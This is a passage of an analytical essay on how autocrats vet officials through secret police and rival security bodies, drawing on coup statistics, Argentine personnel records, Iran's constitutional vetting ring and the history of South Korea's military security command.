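The harm from a shared source depends on how bad the source is. If the three bodies duplicate one another's work 10 per cent of the time, and so catch 80 per cent of the disloyal between them, the figure rises only to 2.7 per cent. It reaches 10.7 per cent if the plotters control the source or have bought all three chiefs. The ruler cannot easily tell these situations apart, because in each he receives three reports that agree.

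Vetting bodies with separate buildings and budgets can still share a source. One informer may sell the same story to several services, which then seem to confirm one another. The services may also start from the same personnel file. If one of them vets the investigators of the others, its chief can choose who will check his work.

### Chains, rings and parallel bodies

A certifier is a person or body whose approval someone needs to hold a sensitive post. In a chain of certifiers, each approves the one below, and the last approves the ordinary officer. This makes clear who is responsible for whom, but nobody checks the top certifier. Adding a certifier above that one would not help, because the new one would need checking too, which is the regress that Hurwicz discussed.

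A single disloyal certifier in a chain can also corrupt everything below it. If each of three certifiers has an independent 10 per cent chance of being disloyal, there is a 27 per cent chance that the chain contains at least one disloyal certifier. If the same three work in parallel and must all approve a candidate, the chance that all three are disloyal is only 0.1 per cent.

In a ring, the last certifier checks the first, so none sits at the top, as with Hurwicz's guards in a circle. Its weakness is that members can trade favours. If two security chiefs vet each other's deputies, each can clear the other's man without a bribe. Laffont and Meleu (1997), in *Reciprocal Supervision, Collusion and Organizational Design*, model two agents who can supervise each other. They find that the principal may do worse when the agents know more about each other, and may do better to drop one of the two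 supervisory roles or give the job to a third party.

Under Iran's constitution, the Supreme Leader has a say in choosing everyone who vets his potential supervisors. The Assembly of Experts, a body of clerics elected by voters, chooses the Leader, supervises him and can dismiss him. The Guardian Council decides who may stand for the Assembly. The Leader appoints six of the Council's twelve members. Parliament elects the other six from a list of jurists drawn up by the head of the judiciary, whom the Leader also appoints, as Xinhua's *Iran's supreme leader reappoints Mohseni-Ejei as judiciary chief* (2026) notes. The Council also screens candidates for parliament.

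Iranian voters elect the Assembly of Experts, which can dismiss the Leader, but they can choose only among candidates the Guardian Council has approved. In 2024 the Council barred Hassan Rouhani, a former president who had sat in the Assembly for more than twenty years, from standing again. Ali Khamenei was Leader for over 36 years, and the Assembly never dismissed him. Its members may have been satisfied with him, but people likely to look for faults had little chance of joining.

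An air strike killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with the United States and Israel. The Assembly then chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. *The Day After Mojtaba* (Dani Shpitz, 2026) describes a struggle in September over who would chair the Assembly. According to Ya Libnan's *Iran reappoints an ultra radical chief justice who calls for avenging Khamenei's* (2026), by July nobody had seen the new Leader since he took over in March. A text message attributed to him still gave the head of the judiciary another five years. The appointments on which the ring depends thus continued while the Leader was out of sight.

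By November, Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* (2026) reported that six men from a council of generals and bureaucrats dominated decision-making. If people around an absent Leader can issue decrees in his name, they can take his place in the ring of vetting bodies without being vetted themselves. The ring's other members have little reason to ask who wrote a decree that keeps them in office.

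Parallel bodies each examine the same candidate and answer to different authorities, so no certifier owes his post to another. This arrangement comes closest to the independence assumed in the three-body example. It is weakest where the reports are collected, which in an autocracy is usually the ruler's office. A private secretary who decides which reports the ruler reads can undo the work of three services. The ruler could avoid this by having one body answer to a parliament and another to a court, but a parliament or court strong enough to protect its investigators could also use them against him.

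### What rivalry costs the ruler

Secrecy between rival bodies helps keep them honest, but it also prevents them from combining their evidence. Suppose a plot can be detected only by connecting a payment, which one service can see, with a meeting, which another can see. If each service notices its own part 80 per cent of the time, a unified service would have both parts 64 per cent of the time. Two services that share nothing would never uncover the plot. Their chiefs also have a motive to withhold evidence, since a rival who receives half of a discovery may take credit for all of it.

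Competition can also produce too many accusations. Kofman and Lawarrée assume that a supervisor cannot frame anybody, but a service with cells and interrogators can produce a false confession. If a chief who accuses a rival gains R when the ruler believes him and loses P when the ruler does not, false accusations benefit him on average once the ruler believes more than P/(R + P) of them. This threshold is one half when the reward and the punishment are equal.

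Services that fear looking lax may also become stricter with everybody. If each of the three bodies raised its catch rate from 80 to 90 per cent by rejecting 20 per cent of loyal candidates instead of 5, only 0.1 per cent of disloyal candidates would pass under the unanimity rule, but the bodies would also reject almost half of the loyal ones. Among 1,000 candidates, 20 of them disloyal, the stricter screening would exclude some 338 more loyal officers, and it would take seven such rounds on average to stop one more disloyal officer.

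Laffont describes a partial remedy by Dewatripont and Tirole, in which one investigator looks for arguments for a decision and another looks for arguments against it. A lone investigator who has found arguments on one side has no reason to look for arguments on the other, because the two would cancel out and he would lose his reward. A ruler could have one body look for grounds to reject an officer and another look for grounds to clear him. This too works only if the two bodies do not collude.

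Another drawback of the unanimity rule is that any one body can veto an appointment. If one of the three is disloyal and approves all its friends, the other two still stop 96 per cent of them, but the disloyal body can block any loyal officer. Under the two-objection rule it cannot block anyone alone, but 36 per cent of its friends get through, because both of the other bodies would have to object. The ruler has to decide whether he is more afraid of a security chief getting his own people appointed or blocking the ruler's.

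Rivalry between services also affects how well they control the public. Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) that every autocrat faces a "coercive dilemma" between guarding against a coup and guarding against popular unrest. To prevent coups, a ruler needs services that are fragmented (overlapping, with no common coordinator) and exclusive (recruited from a narrow social group), whereas controlling unrest requires a unified service with recruits and informers throughout society. No ruler can design services that are best for both purposes, so autocrats build them around the threat that looks greatest when they take power.

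Greitens expects fragmented and exclusive services to be more violent. They gather and analyse intelligence badly, so they cannot pick out the few people who matter and arrest them early. Their agents also have professional and social incentives to escalate. A unified and inclusive service can rely more on surveillance, and it notices sooner when the threat changes.

Her cases broadly fit the argument. In the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, several intelligence and security agencies worked without a coordinating authority, and violence grew during the dictatorship. In Chile, the secret police, DINA, operated alongside the army, navy, air force and national police from 1973 until 1977, when a new agency with authority to coordinate replaced it. Violence was high in the regime's early years and later fell, but by then the junta had already killed or driven out many of its opponents, so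 the reorganisation may explain only part of the decline.

A ruler who divides his services mainly to prevent a coup may still lose power because of his own soldiers. Greitens points out that dictators can fall when their forces refuse to put down protests. Divided services make large protests harder to prevent, so the ruler is more likely to need his soldiers to fire on a crowd. If they refuse, he could be removed without any plot for the vetting bodies to find.

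## Statistical studies of secret police, rival forces and coups

Formal models show how a vetting body could protect or endanger a ruler, but not which happens more often. Political scientists have studied that question indirectly, by counting coup attempts in dictatorships with and without secret police, comparing countries by how many separate armed forces they keep, and tracing the careers of Argentine officers who joined a secret police unit. On average, coup attempts are rarer where secret police exist. It is less clear that the secret police are the reason, and the data include little about how often the services themselves turn on rulers.

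### Secret police and the number of coup attempts

The most direct evidence comes from Choulis's 2021 thesis, which covers autocracies from 1950 to 2010. There were coup attempts in 270 of its 4,412 country-years (one country in one year), or 6.1 per cent. Secret police existed in about a third of the country-years, and 55 of the 117 autocracies had them for at least one year.

Choulis and colleagues counted an agency as secret police only if it met all five criteria of their definition, from political targets to violent policing. Choulis checked candidates from the historical literature against these criteria. He excluded the Malaysian Special Branch, although it monitored communists, because he judged that its main work was foreign intelligence and fighting an insurgency. The Greek Military Police existed before the junta, but he counted it only from the time the junta repurposed it.

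Choulis then estimated how the presence of secret police in one year relates to the probability of a coup attempt in the next. In three models with different control variables, that probability was 4.0, 4.4 and 2.7 percentage points lower where secret police existed. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, from 1.1 to 6.9 points for the first estimate and from 0.5 to 4.8 for the last. The estimated differences are still large relative to the average probability of 6.1 per cent. The coefficients imply that the odds of an attempt were 46 to 57 per cent lower.

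The estimate of 2.7 points comes from the model that also controls for counterbalancing. The counterbalancing measure had no detectable relation to coup attempts, which suggests that secret police affect them in a way that rival armed forces do not. But adding the measure reduced the sample from 2,481 country-years to 2,016 and moved its start from 1951 to 1970. The drop from 4.4 to 2.7 points may therefore be due more to the missing years than to the control for rival forces.

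The data include only overt coup attempts. If secret police arrest plotters who are still recruiting, no attempt is recorded, so the lower rate of attempts fits Choulis's argument that secret police intervene early. It does not show whether they stop plots or deter officers from starting them. The rate also includes any attempts by the secret police themselves, since a coup led by their head would count like any other.

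Choulis finds no relation between secret police and whether an attempted coup succeeds. He argues that secret police who failed to stop a plot before the attempt began have little influence on what follows. Some of these plots may instead have got that far because someone in the service wanted them to. Choulis's estimate is also very imprecise, so a substantial effect in either direction remains possible.

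The yes-or-no measure does not distinguish small agencies from huge ones. Choulis would have preferred to measure size but found the figures too unreliable. For SAVAK, the Shah of Iran's secret police, estimates for 1974 to 1976 range from 3,120 to 60,000 employees. He also relied mostly on English-language sources, which may have made him more likely to find agencies in Europe and the Americas than elsewhere, although the agencies he found are spread fairly evenly across regions.

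Knowing whether a country has secret police also adds little to a forecast of coup attempts. The model with all the other variables scores about 0.76 at telling years with coup attempts from years without, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding secret police raises the score to about 0.77. Secret police may still matter, since a factor can affect coup attempts without improving forecasts much.

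The coup chapter does not appear to have been published as a journal article. Its author has co-written related work on secret police, including the 2024 article by Choulis and colleagues, which finds fewer protests in dictatorships with secret police. In *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression* (2023), Mehrl and Choulis mention the effect on coups only conditionally, writing that secret police may help regimes survive if autocracies that have them suffer fewer coups.

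### Comparing a country with itself

Dictatorships with secret police differ from those without in many ways that control variables may miss, such as their military traditions. One way round this is to use country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself, in years with and without secret police. The method drops every country that never had secret police, always had them or never had a coup attempt, leaving Choulis with 996 country-years.

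In the simplest version, the odds of a coup attempt were about half as high in years with secret police, much as in the main models. With the full set of controls, only 420 country-years remained and the estimated reduction shrank to 17 per cent, with a confidence interval running from a reduction of about two thirds to a doubling of the odds. When Choulis removed the military spending variables, which had many gaps, the sample grew to 969 country-years and the odds were again about half as high.

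This is weaker support than the main results suggest, but it does not refute them. The estimate that lost significance came from a sample too small to tell a large protective effect from a harmful one. The comparison also cannot rule out that something else changed when a country acquired its secret police, such as a new ruler who was better at keeping power.

Coups can also determine whether secret police exist. Plotters who take power often abolish the service that spied on them, and a country that has just had one coup is more likely to have another. Years without secret police may therefore carry a higher risk of a coup because of the earlier one. Choulis reduces this problem by controlling for the time since the last coup attempt.

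He also tries to isolate the effect of secret police with statistical methods that need an instrument, a factor that influences whether a country has secret police and affects coups only through that influence. One model uses the years since the last coup attempt as its instruments, which is hard to accept because his main models use the same variable as a direct predictor of coups. A second model adds a more plausible instrument, whether a neighbouring dictatorship of a similar kind founded a secret police in the previous five years, but it keeps the doubtful ones.

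### Which rulers found a secret police

Whether the association is causal depends partly on why some rulers have secret police and others do not. Mehrl and colleagues looked for predictors of the 31 foundings of secret police in their data from 1951 to 2018. They narrowed 44 candidate variables with the lasso, which shrinks the influence of every variable and drops those that contribute too little. They then checked the selection with a second method and with another statistical form of each model.

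Nine variables remained in all four versions. Foundings were more likely where the ruler had concentrated more power in his own hands, where military spending and income per head were higher, and where protests and movements against the political system were stronger. They were also more likely after successful coups in neighbouring countries. They were less likely in older regimes, in regimes that already repressed civil society heavily, and in countries with more armed disputes with other states.

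A country's own coup attempts and the time since the last one dropped out of every version of the analysis. Mehrl and his co-authors infer that rulers create secret police to keep military threats from forming, and that successful coups in neighbouring countries alert them to the danger. They cite a 2025 study by Ben Hammou and Powell for the idea that rulers adjust their security forces after such coups. The evidence on neighbours is rather weak, though, because the estimate in the lasso model is only about one and a half times its standard error.

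These findings affect whether Choulis's result can be read as causal. If rulers usually founded secret police just after a coup attempt, attempts might become rarer afterwards simply because an unusually dangerous period had passed. This explanation is less likely because recent attempts were not among the predictors selected. It remains possible, however, because with only 31 foundings, a method built to discard weak predictors can easily discard a real one.

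The ruler's personal power is a more serious problem. Mehrl and his co-authors argue that rulers who have concentrated power can found a secret police because the rest of the elite is too weak to stop them. Such an elite may also be too weak to stage a coup. Some of the safety from coups that Choulis finds could therefore be due to the ruler's existing dominance, with the secret police a sign of it. Choulis controls for regime type, which separates personal dictatorships from juntas, but a dictator can be much stronger in his tenth year than in his first even if the regime type stays the same.

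Evidence on protests suggests a bias in the opposite direction. Political instability makes coups more likely in Choulis's models, and Mehrl and colleagues find that secret police are more likely to be founded where there is more protest. Rulers may therefore create these agencies in places that would otherwise have had more coups than average. If so, a simple comparison understates how much the agencies help prevent coups. The two biases could largely cancel out, but nobody knows their sizes.

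The 2025 results also weaken the better of Choulis's instruments. He reports that dictators were more likely to have secret police if a similar neighbour had recently founded one. In the later study, the number of neighbours with secret police did not remain a predictor in any version of the model. The two measures differ, so the findings do not directly contradict each other, but an instrument is of little use unless it reliably predicts which dictators have secret police.

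Choulis counts secret police from the year after their founding because a new agency needs time to build a network of informers. This may hide the risk that the founding itself provokes a coup attempt, since an attempt in the same year counts as one that happened without secret police. There are too few foundings for this to explain the whole result, but it means that the thesis provides little evidence about the months in which a ruler is creating a vetting body and the army can still object. Choulis suggests that fear of such a reaction stops some rulers from founding one.

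Taken together, the studies make it more likely than not that secret police prevent some coups. The figures of 2.7 to 4.4 points are differences between countries with and without secret police, so a ruler should not expect to gain that much by founding an agency.

### Presidential guards and other counterweights

Statistical studies of rival forces are older, and their findings are less favourable to rulers. According to Choulis, studies by Powell (2012), Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) and Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that counterbalancing reduced both the number of coup attempts and their chance of success. Erica De Bruin's 2018 study also found that guards, militarised police and militias made coups more likely to fail, but that they did not make attempts rarer, and that creating a new rival force could raise the risk of an attempt. Her 2020 work adds that armed resistance to a coup can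 turn it into a civil war.

Choulis reran his main model with De Bruin's count of counterweights and again found no reduction in coup attempts, while the result for secret police held. This fits his distinction between the two, in which secret police act at an earlier stage than guards.

Timing is one explanation for why a force that makes coups fail does not discourage officers from trying. Suppose, as before, that success is worth 100 to a plotter and failure −50. A coup now has an even chance of success, so joining is worth 25. Once the ruler has trained a new guard, the chance will fall to 20 per cent and joining will be worth −20. Officers who might never have acted therefore have a reason to act before the guard is ready. Choulis mentions Ghana, where President Kwame Nkrumah was building up paramilitary and co-ethnic units when soldiers deposed him in 1966.

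Another explanation is that rulers build guards because they are already in danger. Mehrl and colleagues cite several studies in which a higher risk of a coup led rulers to create paramilitaries or militias. If so, countries with guards would have had more coup attempts than others even without them, and a guard that deterred some attempts could appear to have no effect. The finding that guards do not reduce attempts is therefore about as open to dispute as the finding that secret police do reduce them.

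Böhmelt and Pilster also found that a ruler can divide his forces too much. Beyond some point, coups become more likely again because no loyal force is strong enough to resist one. Choulis gives the example of Uganda, where Idi Amin overthrew Milton Obote. Obote's security apparatus was too fragmented to respond effectively and included no dominant force loyal to the government.

These results are weaker evidence about rival vetting bodies than the word "counterbalancing" suggests. Böhmelt and Pilster's measure, which Choulis uses, counts effective ground-combat organisations and gives a country with only one a value of 1. It draws on *The Military Balance*, a reference work on armed forces that has little information on secret police. A country with one army and six intelligence services that spy on one another could score the same as a country with one army and no intelligence service.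 The studies test whether rival troops protect rulers, which leaves open whether a second security chief acts as a check on the first.

Mehrl and colleagues give another reason to study counterweights and secret police separately. When they used their secret police models to predict the founding of counterweights, the ruler's personal power, international rivalries and successful coups in neighbouring countries no longer mattered. Protests, income and military spending now tended to make a founding less likely. Rulers seem to create counterweights and secret police in different circumstances, so an average effect for "coup-proofing" as a whole would mix two rather different things.

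### Repression where agencies compete

One study, by Mehrl and Choulis, measures what happens when a secret police force has institutional rivals, though its subject is violence against citizens. It starts from a disagreement over whether secret police reduce or increase that violence. They may reduce it, because people who expect to be caught stay quiet and good files let the regime arrest a few activists instead of terrorising a whole district. But they may also increase it, because they use torture and arbitrary arrest to gather information and need a steady supply of enemies to justify their budgets.

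The data cover non-democracies since the Second World War. Overall, physical repression was higher where secret police existed. The association was strongest for new agencies, which still had to build a reputation, and for agencies that had several rivals with similar tasks. Older agencies and those without rivals were not associated with more repression.

One would expect this if rival services competed by producing arrests. Mehrl and Choulis mention that officers in Stalin's secret police had to meet arrest quotas, whether or not the people they arrested had acted against the regime. They also note that secret police have an interest in making threats to the ruler look serious.

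The extra arrests could include more real conspirators, but the study measures how much violence the state used, not how many of its victims were plotting. If Greitens is right that fragmented services gather worse intelligence, many probably were not. Rulers may also keep more agencies where opposition is stronger, in which case the opposition would explain both the agencies and the violence. For a ruler deciding whether to set vetting bodies against one another, the main lesson is that the number of enemies they report is a poor measure of how well they work.

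### Who joins the secret police

Personnel records come closer than country averages to showing why members of a security service stay loyal, if they do. The best set is from Argentina. Scharpf and Gläßel, in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, studied Intelligence Battalion 601, which directed much of the surveillance, detention and disappearance of thousands of people between 1975 and 1983. The battalion reported to the junta and the army command, and the regular intelligence agencies had to pass their information to it. Because it was part of the army, it only marginally fits most definitions of secret police.

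The records cover all 4,287 officers who graduated from the army's academy between 1947 and 1975, of whom 152 served in the battalion. Scharpf and Gläßel scored each officer by his place in his graduating class, with 0 for the top. An average infantry officer from the top of the class had a 2.5 per cent probability of joining the battalion, compared with 9 per cent for one from the bottom (95 per cent interval 5 to 14 per cent).

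They attribute this to the army's practice of retiring officers it did not promote. Officers with poor graduation results seldom got into the advanced courses that led to senior posts, so many had to leave at a middling rank. Officers with better prospects tended to avoid secret police work because it was unpleasant, which gave weaker officers a chance to stand out. An officer of the Greek Military Police described its recruitment in similar terms: "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities."

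Service in the battalion seems to have helped officers' careers. Its members stayed in the army 16 months longer on average than officers from the same year and of similar class rank, and they retired at higher ranks. Academy results mattered a great deal for promotion elsewhere in the army but made no detectable difference inside the battalion. The battalion's commanders tended to put the weakest graduates in the department that carried out abductions and killings.

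The pattern is clear, but more than nine in ten infantry officers at the bottom of their class never joined the battalion. The 16-month figure comes from comparing officers matched by class rank and year, which does not rule out that the general staff sent men it already favoured to the battalion. Officers could ask to serve there, but the staff decided, so the records reflect both what officers wanted and what their superiors wanted.

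The battalion's commanders could assign agents to departments, but the general staff made the final decision on who joined. Many secret police lack this check, and it may have made the battalion less independent than its reputation suggests.

### Loyal to the ruler, or to whoever promotes them

Scharpf and Gläßel argue that such recruits are loyal because their careers depend on serving the autocrat's interests. Choulis relies on this argument when he says that secret police rarely disobey. But the Argentine data show who joined and how the army rewarded them, not what these men would have done if somebody other than the ruler had offered them a promotion.

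An officer whose career has stalled depends on a patron, but that patron need not be the ruler. In the loyalty condition, a poor academy record makes quitting for a civilian job less attractive. It helps make the ruler's offer better than a usurper's only if the usurper would prefer abler men or intends to abolish the service. An outsider who seized power might well do either, but the service's own chief would have less reason to.

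Scharpf and Gläßel report a detail in the Argentine study that fits this reading: changes in the junta's membership did not affect their results. Underachievers were drawn to the battalion whichever generals were in charge, so the career seems to have attracted them more than any particular leader did. This is weak evidence, because serving successive members of one junta is much easier than helping somebody overthrow it.

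Better evidence comes from the pair's later book, *Making a Career in Dictatorship*, which uses career data on 15,000 Argentine officers. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026), the book identifies two ways people in a regime's apparatus respond when their careers stall. Some join a repressive unit to prove their worth to the current ruler ("detouring"), while others take part in a coup to secure a better future under a new one ("forcing"). Scharpf adds that the same logic applies wherever leaders look for committed allies to overturn a system.

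Career anxiety can thus lead officers either to carry out a ruler's repression or to overthrow him. Reviewing the book, Austin Matthews explains that the choice depends on how much repression the regime needs. Underachievers rebel when they see no other way to advance, while high achievers rebel when the regime consistently promotes colleagues who have done more of its violent work. David Kuehn's review, *Christian Gläßel & Adam Scharpf* (Portal für Politikwissenschaft, 2026), likewise describes officers who have fallen behind as seeking favour with either those in power or a possible successor regime.

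A ruler can therefore count on ambitious mediocrities only while he offers them their best chance of advancement. If he cuts the secret police budget or stops promoting its agents, he leaves trained, frustrated men looking for another employer. If he rewards them generously, he may drive the army's best officers into a plot. He has some control over this balance, but he has to keep supplying money and promotions to maintain it, and he may not notice a mistake until somebody else tries to recruit his men.

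Most of this evidence concerns Argentina. The book also discusses Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and the Gambia, but Matthews was less persuaded by those cases because they lack comparable data. Scharpf and Gläßel say their original argument may not hold under some conditions, such as when intelligence agencies compete and their senior officials may want competent people to outdo their rivals. A ruler who sets several services against one another may then lose any loyalty he gained by hiring men with no other career options.

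The Argentine records also provide little evidence about chiefs. In Battalion 601, colonels served as chiefs and lieutenant colonels headed departments. Scharpf and Gläßel's main result stays the same when they leave out the midlevel officers, so it is based on people who followed orders.

Records like these could support a sharper test. Researchers could compare officers with equally poor prospects who did and did not join the secret police, and see which group later took part in coups, under whom, and against whom. If the agents stayed out of plots even when their own commander was organising one, that would be strong evidence of loyalty to the ruler. If they joined their commander's plots and stayed out of only other people's, their loyalty would be to the service.

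### What the datasets do not record

None of the datasets behind these studies records whether an agency vets other state personnel. De Bruin's data on state security forces include an intelligence variable, but Choulis found that it covered intelligence services in only 22 states and that most of these services were ordinary ones, including the American FBI.

The coup data have a similar gap, as they do not show what share of coups security services have led, or whether services with an appointment veto lead more of them. The standard list by Powell and Thyne, which Choulis uses, records attempts and whether they succeeded. Some researchers also classify the people behind them. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) separates coups by leading officers from other coups, and Choulis also looks at senior and junior officers separately. But a general's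 rank does not show whether he commanded a division or an intelligence service.

Even if somebody added this information, there would be too few cases for a regression to show much about what distinguishes coup attempts led by the secret police. If coup attempts were half as frequent in years with secret police as in other years, Choulis's 1,512 country-years with secret police would contain about 55 attempts. If the secret police led one in ten of those, that would leave five or six, spread over 60 years and several continents.

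Silence would be even harder to count, because a service that knows about a plot and lets it go ahead looks the same in the data as one that never noticed it. Researchers need trial records, memoirs or the service's own files to tell the two apart, and they usually get them after the regime has fallen.

A useful dataset would record for each agency and year whether it could block promotions, whether it could arrest officers, who appointed its chief and whether any other body vetted its staff. For each coup attempt, it would record the organisers' posts and whether the vetting bodies joined, reported the plot or did nothing. Mehrl and colleagues have called for global data on the size, activities and surveillance methods of secret police. Such data would improve on a yes-or-no measure, but they would still omit much of what makes a vetting body dangerous to its ruler unless they also covered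 powers over appointments and arrests.

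## South Korea's military security command, 1977 to 2026

The datasets leave out powers over promotions and arrests, which are easier to see in single cases. South Korea's military security command is one of the best documented. It screened officers for 49 years under four names. Its commander seized power in 1979, and in December 2024 a president used it in a failed self-coup. The government closed it on 31 July 2026 and divided its work among three bodies.

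### Powers

President Park Chung Hee, a general who had taken power in a coup in 1961, created the command in 1977 by merging the counterintelligence units of the army, navy and air force. The merger replaced three units that might have watched one another with a single command under the defence minister. The command's main rival was the civilian Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA).

| Years | Name | What led to the next change |
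|---|---|---|
| 1977–1990 | Military Security Command | Exposure of its files on civilians |
| 1991–2018 | Defense Security Command | Discovery of a plan for martial law |
| 2018–2022 | Defense Security Support Command | A new government's wish to widen its duties |
| 2022–2026 | Defense Counterintelligence Command | The martial law of December 2024 |

The command had all four resources that make a vetting body dangerous. It ran background checks, watched soldiers and often civilians, and could investigate and arrest. The most detailed description of its files comes from Chun In-bum, a retired lieutenant general who wanted to keep them. He said in The Korea Times' *Reforming the shadows* that its reports on selected officers covered their whereabouts, whom they met, and when they reached and left the office. The command sent reports on colonels to their superiors every month and updated its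 reports on generals every week.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Military counterintelligence dissolving after 49 years* notes that the command gathered personnel intelligence to support the promotion of generals. The command did not appoint anybody itself, but a bad report could work as a veto. Under martial law it also had the right to lead joint investigations with other agencies, and in 1979 this mattered more than any of its other powers.

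### How Chun Doo-hwan took power

On 26 October 1979 the KCIA's director, Kim Jae-gyu, shot dead Park and the head of the presidential bodyguard, Cha Ji-chul, at dinner. The prime minister, Choi Kyu-hah, became acting president, declared martial law in almost the whole country and put the army chief of staff, Jeong Seung-hwa, in charge of it. According to the encyclopedia article *1979 South Korean coup d'état*, Jeong gave the murder inquiry to Major General Chun Doo-hwan, who had headed the security command since early that year.

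The inquiry was an ordinary use of the command's investigative power, but it made Chun the person who decided which senior officials were suspects. The Korea Times (2024) gives 6 November as the date of a photograph of Chun announcing the results. He could have ended the inquiry then, but Breen (2010) reports that his investigators wanted to know whether there had been a wider conspiracy and had unanswered questions about Jeong, who by then held the real power.

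The suspicion had some basis, since Kim had invited Jeong to a neighbouring building on the night of the murder. It also suited Chun, because Jeong was reportedly planning to move him to a minor command on the east coast. In terms of the loyalty condition, a transfer would have reduced the future value of Chun's post to almost nothing.

According to The Asia Business Daily's *Woo Kyung-yoon, who expressed frustration over Seung-hwa Jeong's failed promotion*, Chun told Choi that Jeong was deeply involved in the murder. Choi had no other agency that could check this. Chun did not wait for Choi's approval. At about seven in the evening on 12 December, investigators went to Jeong's official residence and took him away. In his *Special Statement by the Minister of National Defense*, which the Wilson Center has published in translation, the defence minister presented the arrest as a step in the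 murder case. He said investigators had discovered something Kim was concealing and had gone to find out whether it was true. He also said that there had been a minor collision with the guards and that other generals were in custody.

Chun could use investigators for what another plotter would have needed troops to do, and he had his justification ready. He used his power of arrest to remove the one man who could lawfully order the army against him.

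That did not decide the matter, because other generals still had troops. On Chun's orders, the 3rd Airborne Brigade attacked the headquarters of the Special Forces to arrest their commander. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Park Jong-gyu abandoned Kim Orang, who collapsed bleeding*, the commander of the 9th Airborne Brigade was meanwhile leading a battalion out of the gate when he received repeated calls telling him to turn back. He radioed the Special Forces commander, got no answer and recalled his men. The army's deputy chief of staff did not know that the brigade was moving until generals from Chun's investigation headquarters protested to him about it. Chun's side was thus better informed about the loyal troops than the officer who should have been directing them. The deputy chief had earlier suggested that neither side send troops, which suited Chun's side because it had already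 made its arrests.

Investigators could not have stormed the Special Forces headquarters, so Chun relied on friends to provide the soldiers who did. Park had favoured the Hana faction, a small group of military academy graduates led by Chun. Insoo Kim (2026) writes in *Post-War Security Sector Reform in South Korea* that its members controlled both the KCIA and the security command. This cannot have been true of the KCIA's director, who was not Chun's ally. But if it was true at lower levels, Park's two main agencies drew on the same network of friends, which can make several checks fail together.

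The loss of the rival probably mattered most before 12 December, when the risk of being reported might have deterred Chun. After Park's murder the KCIA was in no position to report him, because its director was in a cell and its officials were potential suspects in an inquiry that Chun ran. Any warning they gave Choi about Chun would have looked like an attempt to escape blame. The bodyguard had also lost its chief.

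Chun then made sure no rival would recover. Country Studies' *General Chun Doo Hwan* records that he took over the KCIA in April 1980 while already heading the security command. After 17 May he closed the universities, banned political gatherings and censored all publications. Troops crushed protests in Gwangju, and he became president later that year.

Jeong went to prison, and in 1993, after his release, he filed a complaint of mutiny against Chun and Roh Tae-woo, Chun's accomplice and successor as president, according to the Wilson Center's *Jeong Seung-hwa*. The case took almost as long to reach the courts as Park had spent in power. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a life sentence for Chun.

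### Reforms that left the core in place

Direct presidential elections resumed in 1987, but voters elected Roh, who had also headed the security command. In October 1990 a conscript, Yoon Seok-yang, deserted with files showing that the command was watching about 1,300 civilians, including leading opposition politicians. Roh dismissed the defence minister and the commander, and the command got a new name on 1 January 1991. It still both gathered information on officers and investigated them.

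The Korea Herald credits the civilian governments of the 1990s with limiting the command's main tasks to military affairs, but the limits did not hold very well. In 2011 it came out that a member of the command had been collecting civilians' records from the national health insurer for three and a half years. An appeal court later found that a former commander had ordered investigators to identify people who criticised the president online under nicknames. In 2021 the Supreme Court sent parts of that case back for the appeal court to decide again (2021Do2030).

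A dispute in 2013 shows how the command used its reports on officers after South Korea became a democracy. Its chief, Jang Kyung-wook, told the president's office that field commanders were complaining about the defence minister's choice of generals. He did this without the minister's knowledge, although the command was part of the ministry. Jang lost his post after six months, and the minister reportedly ordered an end to such secret reports. Jang told a newspaper that keeping the minister in check was the command's "principal responsibility". His successor was a close friend of the president's brother.

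Jang had a point, because if the minister was filling the top posts with his own favourites, as the report alleged, the president needed to hear about it from someone who did not work for the minister. But the arrangement also let the command choose which superior to inform, and gave both the president and the minister a reason to want an ally in charge of it.

The next reform followed the discovery of a 2017 document in which the command had planned for martial law in case President Park Geun-hye, Park Chung Hee's daughter, survived her impeachment and protests continued. In 2018, Moon Jae-in's government replaced the command with a successor under a new decree that limited the share of posts soldiers could hold.

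In 2022 the government of Yoon Suk Yeol began loosening those rules. The defence minister's draft decree widened the command's duties in areas such as cyber and satellite security, gave it a right to request data from the units it served, and dropped the limit on soldiers. Park Sun-won, a lawmaker of the party now in power, later said that the command under Yoon had restored 12 of the 47 functions it had lost. Asia News Network's *South Korea's Defence Counterintelligence Command to disband after 49 years* quotes him as saying that the 12 included intelligence collection for planned internal investigations. Park is partisan, but the draft decree is consistent with his account. A president can issue such a decree without parliament, so the next president can reverse it the same way.

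Critics of reform can fairly object to one change under Moon. The command had been required to audit security at the Korea Defense Intelligence Command, a military spy unit, every other year. According to Daum's *No external audit in seven years of military intelligence agency*, Moon's government revised the decree and ended outside audits. In 2024 prosecutors charged a civilian official of the unit with selling secrets. The Korea Times' *Intel unit behind major secrets leak did not undergo external security audit* reports that he confessed to having worked for a suspected Chinese agent since 2017. An audit every two years might not have caught him, but nobody outside military intelligence audited the unit for seven years.

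### Martial law in December 2024

Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Within three hours parliament voted to end it, and he lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office in April 2025, found that the defence minister had told the command's chief, Yeo In-hyung, to locate 14 people, including the speaker of parliament and party leaders, so that they could be arrested if necessary. Yoon telephoned Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, the KCIA's successor, and told him to support the command. Yeo then asked Hong to find the people on the list.

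The command had no working rival in 1979, but in 2024 it needed help from a rival agency, and Hong refused. He became one of the main witnesses against Yoon. His refusal is some evidence that a second agency can obstruct a plot even when the president is behind it, though in this case the obstruction depended heavily on one man's decision.

A lawmaker quoted by Kim Arin (2025) in The Korea Herald argued instead that the civilian agency was kept from taking an active part in martial law because it had lost its power to investigate national security crimes to the police. He was refusing the agency's request to regain that power at the time, which gave him a reason to make this argument. The two explanations are compatible, since an agency without investigators is less useful to a president who wants arrests.

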